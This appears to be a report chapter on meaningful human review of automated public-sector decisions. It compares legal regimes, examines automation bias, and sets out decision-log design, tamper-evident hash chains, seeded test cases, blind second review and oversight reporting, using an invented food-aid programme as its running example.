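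California's privacy regulations count a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, a business using the software to make a significant decision about work, housing, lending, education or health care must generally provide advance notice, a way to opt out and an explanation on request. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not bind government agencies or most charities, and the state has separate requirements for health insurers.

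Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and ranks systems by impact on four levels. A human must make the final decision at the top two levels, while software may decide alone at the other two. A department must therefore judge how serious and how reversible a decision is before it knows whether it needs a reviewer. A benefit refusal may look reversible because the claimant can appeal, even if she is evicted before she wins.

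In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test it before using it, assess its impact, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum also covers AI used on an agency's behalf, so it probably applies to the Medicare contractors in the WISeR programme.

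Australia announced a framework for automated decisions in July 2026 and has also added a disclosure duty to its Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes or informs decisions that significantly affect people, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. The duty can apply when software is a key factor in a human's decision, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), but it does not require a human to be involved.

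Even disclosing that they automate decisions would be a change for most agencies. In October 2025 the regulator looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17 per cent) disclosed on their official publication pages that they did so, and none had published a policy on it (Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*). The government has indicated support for a right to ask how significant automated decisions are made, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

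| Rule | Who it covers | What the reviewer must be able to do | Proof required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations based in the EU, and some others dealing with people there | Weigh the case and change the result | Evidence that the organisation complies | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Understand, question, override and stop the system | Technical documents and logs; an impact assessment from some users | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
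| UK, Article 22A | Organisations subject to UK data-protection law | Understand the system, consider the facts and change the result in time | A record of the person's involvement, under the draft guidance | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California privacy rules | Larger for-profit businesses | Interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision | A risk assessment | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
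| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Make the final decision in higher-impact cases | A published impact assessment | No fines; internal measures |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including AI used for them | Oversee the system and intervene | Testing and an impact assessment | No fines; the agency must stop using the system |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Federal agencies and larger businesses | No requirement | A statement in the privacy policy | Civil penalties |

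The maximum fine is a poor guide to how well a rule protects people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22, although that link should be confirmed in the regulator's decision. Canada's directive carries no fines, but its published assessments can let outsiders question a system before it harms anyone.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

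The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), whose 2025 paper described Poland's job-seeker profiles, gives other reasons why a reviewer who meets a legal definition may still fail. One is the mistaken assumption that a decision cannot be automated if a human supervises it. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used software to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions, but in practice they often followed the software. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is operating automatically when people rely heavily on its suggestions. This is close to the SCHUFA ruling, although the paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

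A system also may not pass difficult cases to a person. The food-aid formula gave its estimate for household B without indicating any uncertainty, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers would have missed the family.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. This is a problem for laws that rely on reviewers understanding the output. The finding is a weaker objection to explaining a decision to the person it affects, who may know which fact is wrong, as household B does.

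Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to favour the company's interests. A reviewer who does this could have the authority and training that the AI Act requires and still approve discriminatory results.

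The paper collects failures of oversight and does not estimate how often oversight works. The Colorado child-protection trial shows that oversight can work. Robodebt is also an imperfect example. The EDPS describes it as a scheme in which staff approved debt notices without proper review, but the department had designed it to handle most cases without an officer.

The EDPS followed the paper with a checklist in 2026. According to DLA Piper, it covers whether reviewers can override, suspend or disregard the system, and whether the organisation trains them and investigates failures. The checklist is for EU institutions, but any organisation could use it. DLA Piper advises testing the actual workflow, including whether reviewers have enough time, as well as the written policy.

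## What a decision log must record

Britain's draft guidance tells organisations to record how each reviewer took part in a decision. An auditor who opens the file a year later needs to know what data the software had, what the reviewer looked at, and whether the result could have been different. The decision log (the record for each case) has to include this information, not just a name and a time, because by then the formula may have changed and no reviewer will remember one file among thousands.

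### One household's entry

The table shows a possible entry for household B, the family with the donated roof, in the ten-household version of the food programme. In this example, the agency asks reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the score.

| Field | Entry for household B |
|---|---|
| Input data as it stood | Survey of 2 March: five people, metal roof, no phone, livestock or tools |
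| Formula and rules | Formula version 3, rule set 7 |
| Score, rank and cut-off | 34 dollars a person; 6th of 10; four rations, the last at an estimate of 29 |
| Options on the screen | Suggested answer "refuse"; reviewer may accept, change or request a visit |
| Evidence available | Survey form (opened); photograph of the house (not opened) |
| First judgement | Eligible, at 10:14:23 |
| Score shown | 10:14:24 |
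| Final decision | Refuse, at 10:14:41 |
| Reason | "Above the cut-off" |
| Reviewer | Number 14; opened the case at 10:14:05 |
| Result released | Refused, 13 March |
| Appeal | 2 April: charity confirms that it gave the roof; new estimate 20, rank 2; ration in the next round |

The reviewer first thought the family eligible, then refused it 17 seconds after seeing the software's score. An auditor who saw only the final decision would assume that the reviewer had agreed with the software. The recorded reason only repeats the software's result. An auditor who opens the photograph and finds the charity's stamp on the roof can see that the reviewer could have discovered the mistake before the food ran out. The log must list the evidence that the reviewer did not open, because otherwise nobody could tell this case from one with no photograph.

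Each log entry should include the cut-off score, because it depends on the stock in the warehouse. If there had been six rations, the family would have received one with the same score. The agency should also record the released result separately from the reviewer's decision, since an overnight recalculation could undo a reviewer's change. It should record both what reviewers had the authority to do and which buttons they saw. Australia's aged-care software still had an override button after assessors had lost the right to use it.

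### Replaying an old decision

Replay means running the old version of the software on the stored data to see whether it produces the recorded result. For household B, formula version 3 gives 34 dollars, which matches the record. To check the rank, the auditor also needs the other nine estimates, so the agency must keep a copy of that day's full list. The auditor can then change one fact at a time. Removing the roof from the data shows that the roof alone kept the household from getting its ration.

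Replay fails if the agency overwrites old data. Suppose staff correct the roof entry after the appeal and keep only the new version. The software would then return 20, and the reviewer would seem to have refused a family in second place. Replay also fails if the agency doesn't keep old formulas. Jordan's aid fund kept adjusting its formula, so anyone checking a refusal from 2022 would need the weights in force on the day of the refusal.

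Machine-learning systems are harder to replay. The agency has to keep every trained version of the model, along with the supporting software and any random numbers the program used. If the program looked something up in a government database, the log must contain the result, because the same lookup may return a different one later.

A successful replay confirms the calculation. It can't show that the survey was accurate, and it can't reproduce what the reviewer was thinking.

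### Append-only storage and chained hashes

Replay is unreliable if someone can edit the stored data without being noticed. In append-only storage, staff can add entries but not change or delete them, so they make corrections in new entries and the old ones stay visible. An administrator with enough access may still get around this restriction, but chained hashes make such tampering detectable.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a chain, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. In a simple example where each entry is a number, the computer multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits, starting from a hash of 5.

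| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate | 34 | 3 × 5 + 34 = 49 | 49 |
| 2. Seconds spent on the case | 36 | 3 × 49 + 36 = 183 | 83 |
| 3. Estimate after appeal | 20 | 3 × 83 + 20 = 269 | 69 |

Suppose a manager changes 36 seconds to 90 to make the review look more careful. The second hash should now be 37, but the log still has 83. If the manager replaces it with 37, the third hash must change to 31. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes in this way, so the agency should send the latest hash to an outside body, such as an ombudsman, every day. If the ombudsman holds 69 and the agency's chain ends in 31, somebody has altered an entry. The outside copy would also reveal that a manager had deleted the third entry, which the log alone would not show because the first two entries would still fit together.

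The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing 36 seconds to 136 gives 283, which leaves the hash at 83. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two different inputs with the same hash.

A chain that matches an outside copy is good evidence that nobody has changed the entries since the agency sent that copy, but it is not evidence that the entries were true when they were recorded. If the software opens every photograph automatically and records that the reviewer opened it, the chain will preserve that false entry. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a manager telling reviewers to stop requesting visits.

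### How eCAT's screens shape the recorded reasons

Reviewers can record only the reasons that the form allows. In 2009, the US Social Security Administration began a national rollout of its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for the examiners who decide disability claims. eCAT leads examiners through the agency's five-step test for disability but does not score claimants. Each answer determines what the examiner sees next. For example, if an examiner enters that a claimant is working, questions about the work appear. eCAT then produces a written explanation, which a judge may read on appeal.

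The screens seem to prevent omissions. In *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the SSA Office of the Inspector General sampled 500 decisions, 366 made with eCAT and 134 without. It checked whether examiners had addressed four issues required where relevant, such as whether a claimant's account of the symptoms was credible. It found 11 omissions in the cases without eCAT and none in the cases with it.

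But the inspectors did not check whether examiners had dealt with the issues correctly. Examiners using eCAT approved 39 per cent of claims and those not using it approved 50 per cent, against a national average of about 36 per cent. The inspectors suggested that applying policy more consistently could bring approval rates closer to the average. They may be right, but nobody had assigned cases to eCAT at random, and a rate near the average can still include many wrong decisions.

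The inspectors also heard from 52 judges and legal advisers who decide appeals. Thirty-six found the explanations sufficient, four did not, and the other 12 were less definite. One complained that the "cookie-cutter approach" made it too easy to give quick answers with little comment. Another could not tell whether a doctor or an examiner had written a medical assessment, although only a doctor's assessment counted as a medical opinion. A log should therefore name the author of each part of an explanation, as well as the person who signed the decision.

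Recording the time of each answer would help an auditor spot explanations written after the decision, because an examiner who fills in the whole form just before signing has probably already decided. In one state, offices that had missed the eCAT team's training reported that most examiners decided first and filled in the screens afterwards, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011). The documents did not always contain the full reasoning.

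Mandatory screens can also rule out a line of reasoning before anyone opens a case. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that a court would then see no trace of the missing argument and have no reason to ask about it. His main example is an eCAT update that stopped examiners from letting one rule, number 204.00, dictate the outcome of a claim. But the software seems to enforce a published policy, which weakens the example. Written guidance from the Social Security Administration (2024) allows examiners to use the rule only as a framework.

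The stronger of Talbert's two examples is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment software could make about detained people. One study estimated that this halved releases. Someone reading only the later case files might conclude that the software had found nobody suitable for release. To prevent that mistake, an agency has to keep a dated copy of every version of the screens, with a note of which options it added or removed and who approved the change.

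Where a reason is stored can matter too. The Social Security Administration has been introducing a newer system, DCPS, but its *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* still mentioned eCAT alongside it in March 2026. An archived agency message told eCAT users to explain a claimant's transferable skills in the vocational section, and DCPS users to put the same explanation in a case note. An auditor who searched only one place would wrongly conclude that examiners using the other system had given no reasons.

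The Social Security Administration rewrote its rules on written reasons in March 2026 (*Rationale Preparation (Initial Claims)*, 2026). Its *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026) bars examiners from relying on stock phrases such as "the individual's symptoms have been considered" when they evaluate symptoms, and requires them to explain how the symptoms fit the evidence. A similar rule would have barred "above the cut-off" as a reason for refusing household B. Examiners include case notes in the official explanation only if the notes are material to the decision, and put the rest in a separate worksheet. This keeps the explanation readable, but an auditor should be able to see the worksheet too, in case the examiner misjudged what was material.

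### Reviewability

Household B's entry shows that the roof added 14 dollars to its estimate, but not who chose that figure or why. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose keeping records of the whole process so that outsiders can answer such questions. They call this reviewability and divide the process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards. Choosing the 14-dollar figure was part of building the model. The legal advice on Robodebt was part of commissioning, and no log of individual debts would have contained it.

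The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts generally ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the result was right. They may ask whether the official considered all the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones, and made the decision personally. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a court can check much of this without understanding how the model works, by looking at the factors the designers chose, the data they used and the output the official relied on.

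They insist that organisations record "what actually occurs", because daily practice often departs from the manual, as it did in the eCAT offices that filled in the screens afterwards. But they warn against recording everything, since an investigator may be unable to find the important facts in a huge archive. Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will use them.

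Reviewability is a way of planning records, and Cobbe and colleagues leave each organisation to decide exactly what to record. They had not tested whether reviewability helps investigators find more errors. They acknowledge that good records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

### Public algorithm registers

Some governments publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. The researchers worked with four city employees, two people from municipal ombudsmen's offices and two from campaign groups.

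According to the register, caseworkers made the final decisions. One campaigner noted that the register could not show their working conditions, such as whether they had time to disagree with Avola. The entry for two risk assessments read "Yes", without the findings or participants' names. Campaigners also could not tell whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software.

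The city let the researchers read one of the assessments. When asked how it measured errors, the city had called them "so marginal that no number can be attached", and according to the document, nobody tracked error metrics. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and a study with eight participants cannot show how often Avola was wrong. But the city had no figures to support its claim that errors were rare.

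Registers still have some value. A campaigner can use one to find out that a system exists and which law it applies, then request more documents. De Troya and colleagues also cite research suggesting that filling in a register makes organisations examine their own systems. A register would be more useful if each entry gave the software version, the date of the last test, the error rates and the number of decisions that reviewers changed. None of this requires publishing anything about an individual household.

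### What the AI Act requires

Once its postponed duties begin, the EU's AI Act will require less detail than household B's entry contains. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that suppliers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These include the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the match. The Act has no equivalent list for benefits software, so a supplier could argue that a log needs to record only scores and system errors, and not the evidence a reviewer opened.

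Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. A year after a refusal, an organisation that deleted its logs at six months could show an auditor how the software was meant to work, but not what happened to household B. An agency that may reopen old decisions, as Robodebt did, should keep the evidence for as long as it claims that power.

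### Protecting the people in the log

Longer storage also gives thieves and hostile governments more time to get the data. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including detainees and families separated by war. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had passed data on Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The UN refugee agency, which had helped collect the data, said it had asked for the refugees' consent. Neither case involved a decision log, but a full log can reveal more than a list of recipients. It may hold a photograph of a recipient's house, a note on a child's disability, and a complaint against a village leader. Cobbe and colleagues warn that police and surveillance agencies may also want such records.

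An agency can reduce the danger by storing names separately from decisions. The log would identify household B only by a random number, and a different office would keep the list that links numbers to names. An auditor checking the formula would never need that list, while an appeal panel could ask for one name at a time. Neighbours may still recognise the only family of eleven in a small village, so the agency should leave out exact locations unless a decision depends on them, and give auditors a sample of cases instead of the whole log. It should also record who opens each file and why.

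The agency can delete case records when they are due for deletion without breaking an append-only chain, if it puts only a hash of each record in the chain and keeps the record itself elsewhere. It should add a long random number to each record before calculating the hash, and delete that number along with the record. Otherwise someone could try every likely combination of family size, roof and phone until one produced the same hash.

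The agency could delete different parts of the log at different times. For example, it might destroy photographs and the link to names two years after the last possible appeal, keep the numbered entries for five years, and keep only totals after that. It would have to pause these periods for cases under open appeal or investigation.

Reviewers also have reasons to fear the log. It times their work to the second, and managers may use the times to push them to go faster, as managers at Cigna could with monthly scorecards. Reviewers who know that short times look bad may also leave a file open while they do something else. The agency should use the log to check decisions, not to set pay or productivity targets. Managers could ordinarily see only team figures, with reviewers' names stored separately, as households' names are. But staff can't be completely anonymous, because an investigator must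 be able to find out who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds and whether a manager had told them to.

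## Testing reviewers and reporting to directors

A decision log records what each reviewer did, but someone still has to check whether the reviewer was right. The override rate is the easiest figure to get from a log, but on its own it is almost no help in checking this.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose the invented food-aid agency has a north office and a south office. Each reviews 1,000 cases, 50 of which the software got wrong. The catch rate is the share of those wrong results that reviewers correct. The wrongful-override rate is the share of the software's correct results that they change.

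| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% (40 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |
| Wrongful-override rate | 2% (19 of 950) | 5.2% (49 of 950) |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Errors left after review | 29 (2.9%) | 89 (8.9%) |

The north office cut the number of errors from 50 to 29, while the south office raised it to 89, so the south office's applicants would have been better off with no review. A director who saw only the override rates would think the two offices were equally good.

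If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful-override rate, then:

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

These formulas assume that every wrongful override creates an error and that every catch produces the right result. Both assumptions hold when there are only two possible answers. With eight funding levels, as in Australia's aged care, a reviewer could rightly reject level 3 and then pick the wrong replacement. When the number of rations is fixed, an override can also create or remove a second error at the cut-off.

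Review reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of its correct results that they wrongly override. When the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it produces 19 correct results for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the wrongful-override rate. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors must therefore override fewer than 4.2 per cent of the correct results. If the agency improves the formula until it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, that limit falls to 0.8 per cent, so better software makes it harder for reviewers to reduce errors, even before automation bias is considered.

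An outside audit cited by the EDPS (2025) found that police in Spain followed the recommendations of Viogén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Officers could produce a figure like that whether they were as good as the north office's reviewers or as bad as the south office's. To tell which, an auditor has to measure separately how often officers catch the software's errors and how often they wrongly override it.

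### Seeded cases

Exam boards in England do something like this with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers that look like ordinary work. *Exam marking* (2018), published by the exam regulator Ofqual, describes how senior examiners pick real student answers, agree on the right mark for each, and decide how far another examiner may reasonably differ. If the agreed mark on an eight-mark question is 6, an examiner who gives 5, 6 or 7 might pass.

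The examiners then mark these answers among the others in their queues, without knowing which they are. Anyone who gives a mark outside the range must stop marking that question until a team leader has reviewed their work and given feedback. The board may also correct the examiner's earlier marks, as Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains.

Seeding is routine in exam marking, but its use in food aid is inferred from that practice. The agency could take closed cases whose facts its visitors have confirmed, change the names and other identifying details, and put them in the queue with the software's original answers. One case might be a family with a donated roof that shows the charity's stamp in the photograph. The reviewer must be able to find the correct answer from the evidence on the screen or by making a check. Otherwise, the reviewer could be blamed for a fault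 in the survey.

An agency needs fairly few seeds to show that a team is good. If reviewers caught only 80 per cent of errors, their chance of catching 14 out of 14 would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent. An agency that sees 14 catches in a row can therefore reject a catch rate of 80 per cent or less at the 5 per cent level. Thirteen would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5 per cent. A test planned to allow one miss would need 22 seeds.

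A miss is much weaker evidence that a reviewer is bad, because someone who catches 90 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 14. The calculation treats the seeded errors as independent and typical of the software's mistakes. If all 14 involved metal roofs, catching them would show only that reviewers had learned about metal roofs.

A reviewer who overrides everything would also catch all 14 seeded errors, so the agency has to seed correct results as well. To reject a wrongful-override rate of 2 per cent or more, it would need reviewers to leave all of 149 correct cases unchanged. If two experts each spend an hour agreeing on the answer to each of the 163 cases, preparing the set takes 326 hours. The agency can divide the cases among its twenty reviewers, about eight each, but it then learns only how the team performs on average.

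### How seeded tests go wrong

Reviewers may come to recognise the seeded test cases, perhaps because the families never answer the phone, and may warn each other about them. Managers who want a good result can choose easy cases. US airports have had similar trouble with covert tests, in which role players try to take forbidden items through security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined these tests in *Aviation Security* (2016).

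The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted reported difficulty finding anonymous role players. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports. An aid agency could guard against the same problem by having outsiders write some of its seeds and comparing reviewers' scores on those with their scores on the rest.

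Seeded test cases must not affect real recipients. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that exam boards give the student the mark the senior examiners agreed on, whatever the tested examiner decides. The food-aid agency should keep its test households out of the ranking, because one of them could take a ration or push household D below the line. Its software should intercept any visit or payment that a reviewer requests for a test household. Before the final list is released, someone outside the review team should check that every household on it is real and that no real household was removed along with the test households.

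The tests also take reviewers' time away from real applicants, so the agency should subtract that time when it calculates how many cases reviewers can handle. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests introducing artificial anomalies regularly, but only where this harms neither individuals nor the reviewers' performance.

Outside auditors can test a whole pipeline with invented applicants. GAO applied for subsidised health insurance for four invented people, and the federal marketplace approved all four applications for 2024, according to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025). Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that 18 of the 20 invented applicants in a second batch had subsidised coverage as of September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

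These results show a weakness in the checks, but GAO warns that they do not generalise to all enrollees. They also cover only applicants who should have been refused. To test for wrongful refusals, auditors would have to invent applicants whose paperwork shows they qualify but whom the software is likely to misjudge.

### Blind second review

Seeded test cases can contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. A blind second review can catch other kinds. The agency draws a random sample of real cases and gives each to a second reviewer, who sees neither the software's result nor the first decision. Exam boards use a version of this for some essay subjects. A second examiner marks the script without seeing the first mark, and a third settles any large difference.

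Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer matters. Ofqual notes that team leaders who can see an examiner's mark are more likely to agree with it. The EDPS says that having two people judge independently, rather than having one check the other's decision, reduces the influence of the first decision.

Disagreements still need a third person to resolve them. The south office accepted 941 of the software's results, of which 40 were wrong. If second reviewers check all 941, find 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly dispute 2 per cent of the correct results, they will raise 50 disagreements, of which 32 will be real errors. At the same rates, they will raise about 27 in the north office, where only 10 of the accepted results were wrong, and 8 of those disagreements will be real errors. Judged by the number of disagreements, the south office looks about twice as bad as the north, but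 it let through four times as many errors.

The sample has to include both approvals and refusals, and both accepted results and overrides. The EDPS suggests, as an example, sampling 10 per cent of decision logs. Reviewing a tenth of 60,000 cases at ten minutes each would take 167 six-hour working days. A random sample of 400 would take 11 days, and the margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample, as the calculation for Jordan showed. The agency should use some of the time it saves to review larger samples of groups the formula may misjudge.

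A manager can distort the result by choosing the sample or by assigning the second reviews to close colleagues. Software should therefore draw the cases at random and assign them to another office. Even an honest second reviewer will repeat a mistake if the evidence is missing from the file. If the form describes household B's roof only as "metal", neither reviewer can tell from it who paid for the roof. Visits to a sample of rejected households can catch this kind of error.

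The EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample don't benefit unless the agency fixes the underlying fault. A food-aid agency could do its second reviews before releasing rations, while it still has some to give.

Many benefits decisions in the United States already get a second review, though it is not necessarily blind. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main federal food-aid programme, states recheck about 50,000 household files a year, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of those, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*.

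### Judging before seeing the score

An agency can also ask reviewers to record their own answers before they see the software's, so that it can tell how the software changes their minds. In the invented results below, reviewers judged 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers.

| | Right at first | Right after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong (50 cases) | 35 | 15 |
| Software right (950 cases) | 850 | 930 |
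| All cases | 885 | 945 |

The score made the reviewers more accurate overall, so not every change of mind should be counted as automation bias. But it also led them to miss most of the errors they would have caught alone, and they were slightly less accurate than the software, which was right 950 times.

The first answers are useful even if reviewers later abandon them. They differed from the software's in 135 cases. Only the reviewer was right in 35 of these, and only the software was right in the other 100. If the agency sent those 135 cases to a second person, that person would see 35 of the 50 software errors while checking less than a seventh of all cases. This routing rule is an inference from the arithmetic and would need a trial.

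The EDPS recommends that reviewers give their own judgement before seeing the software's when the task is not urgent, and cites radiology, where some clinicians do this. The main drawback is that reviewers have to judge every case unaided, so the software no longer saves them much time. Tired reviewers may enter a guess to see the score sooner, or look up the score on another screen. Seeded test cases can expose guessing, because guessed first answers would be little better than chance.

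A cheaper test is to hide the score on a random sample of cases, as the Colorado child-protection trial did for a random half of households. The agency would learn how well its reviewers do without the software. By following up both groups, it could also learn whether showing the score improves outcomes, although a small agency might need years to collect enough cases.

### Training, and what reduces automation bias

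Before exam marking begins, each examiner must show they can mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. A similar entry test for allocation reviewers should include cases where the software is wrong, cases where it is right but looks wrong, and cases where the right step is to ask for more evidence. Reviewers should then be told which cases they got wrong and why.

The EDPS says training should also explain how the system works, what reviewers can do when it fails, and which mistakes matter most. At the food-aid agency, a reviewer needs to know whether wrongly refusing a destitute family is worse than giving food to one that could manage without it. Two competent reviewers who answer that question differently will override different cases, and neither will learn much from a seeded test that scores the other's decision as correct.

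Experiencing an automated system's mistakes during training may reduce automation bias. The EDPS cites research that found this effect in the control of industrial processes, so its relevance to benefits offices is uncertain. Social workers in the Colorado trial practised on cases where the score alone would mislead them, but the trial did not test the effect of that training separately.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. One study cited by the EDPS found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. Another found that explanations can increase it. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that concluded that explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. By that standard, a note that the metal roof added 14 dollars to household B's estimate might help a reviewer, but a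 list of 57 weights probably would not.

Reliance can also grow after training ends. Spatola reports that people in his research who received direct answers from software came to rely on it more, and were then less able to notice even obvious mistakes. A reviewer who passes a test in the first week may therefore fail it three months later. The agency should repeat the seeded test at intervals and give refresher training when scores fall, although the best interval is unknown.

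It should also retrain reviewers whenever the software changes. If version 4 of the formula drops the metal roof and starts counting solar panels, reviewers who learned to look for donated roofs will be checking for an error the formula no longer makes. The EDPS advises organisations to reconsider their whole oversight procedure after each update, and to test reviewers periodically without the software. Reviewers would need that practice if directors ever had to switch the software off. The EDPS gives the extreme example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots had too little training in flying the aircraft manually when the automation failed.

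Training cannot make up for a lack of time. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after distressing or high-stakes decisions. At ten minutes a case, a six-hour day allows 36 cases, compared with the 600 a day in the invented programme. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft from the Dutch data-protection authority, sensibly addresses the people who design the review as well as those who carry it out, since reviewers cannot set their own quotas.

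Reviewers also need to be confident that a justified disagreement will not count against them, a point the UK's ICO made in 2019, according to Data Protection Report. Managers should judge them on the quality of their reasons and on cases a third person has settled, never on how many overrides they make. When a well-reasoned override turns out to be wrong, managers should give the reviewer feedback. If one reviewer keeps making bad decisions, the agency needs a way to recheck that person's earlier cases, an expectation also set out in *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit. The agency should first find out whether the screen, the caseload or the training caused the mistakes.

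### A one-page report for directors

The EDPS and the ICO both want organisations to report the results of such tests to senior management. The draft below shows how the food-aid agency might do it for one round. All the figures and triggers are invented.

| Measure | Result | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 36 seconds a case; timed trials show that ten minutes are needed | Less time than needed | Delay refusals; add reviewers or cut the caseload |
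| Software errors | 20 of 400 in blind second review | More than 40 | Stop the software and use the fallback |
| Catch rate | 9 of 30 seeded errors | Fewer than 20 | Recheck accepted results; retrain |
| Wrongful overrides | 1 of 150 correct test cases | More than 6 | Require a second opinion on overrides |
| Errors among the rejected | 14 of 400 households visited, or about 1,260 of 36,000 | More than 20 | Stop refusing people on the score alone |
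| Households missing from the list | Not measured | No figure for two rounds | Commission a survey |
| Appeals | 350 received; 120 succeeded; 25 of those households got food this round | Fewer than half of successful households fed | Hold back more rations |
| Staff warnings | 3 open, the oldest for 24 days; full text attached | No written answer within 14 days | Named director answers or pauses the release |

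In this report, rejecting a household counts as an error if it was poorer than the last household to get a ration. This separates selection mistakes from rejections caused by the food shortage.

If the estimates are taken at face value, the reviewers helped a little. They would have caught about 900 of the software's 3,000 errors and added 380 of their own, leaving 2,480. But the 95 per cent range for the catch rate runs from about 15 to 49 per cent, so even at the top of that range they would have missed about half the errors.

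The override rate can be used to check the test results, which imply a rate of 0.05 × 9/30 + 0.95 × 1/150, or 2.1 per cent. If the log showed 6 per cent, the samples might be misleading, or reviewers might be treating test cases differently from real ones. Directors should then ask whether the reviewers have learned to recognise the tests.

Directors should set the triggers before they see any results, or they will be tempted to choose numbers the agency has already met. The ICO expects organisations to document their target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, but lets them choose the values. The trigger of 20 catches out of 30 is a reasonable compromise. A team that really catches 80 per cent of errors would fall below it in about one round in 40, and a team that catches half would fall below it in 19 rounds out of 20.

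A missing figure should count as a failure. In 2013 nearly 14 per cent of US airports reported no results from the system that tests screeners by projecting images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags. TSA had switched the tests off on some new machines because the software was incompatible, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. Headquarters had no regular process for checking which airports had reported. In October 2016 TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data, according to GAO.

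### Slowing, stopping and choosing what to measure

The agency's response should depend on the fault. If the software is accurate but the reviewers are overworked, the agency can release food to selected households on time and delay final refusals until reviewers have checked them, holding back some rations in the meantime. If the software is often wrong, adding reviewers is a poor remedy. The EDPS says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

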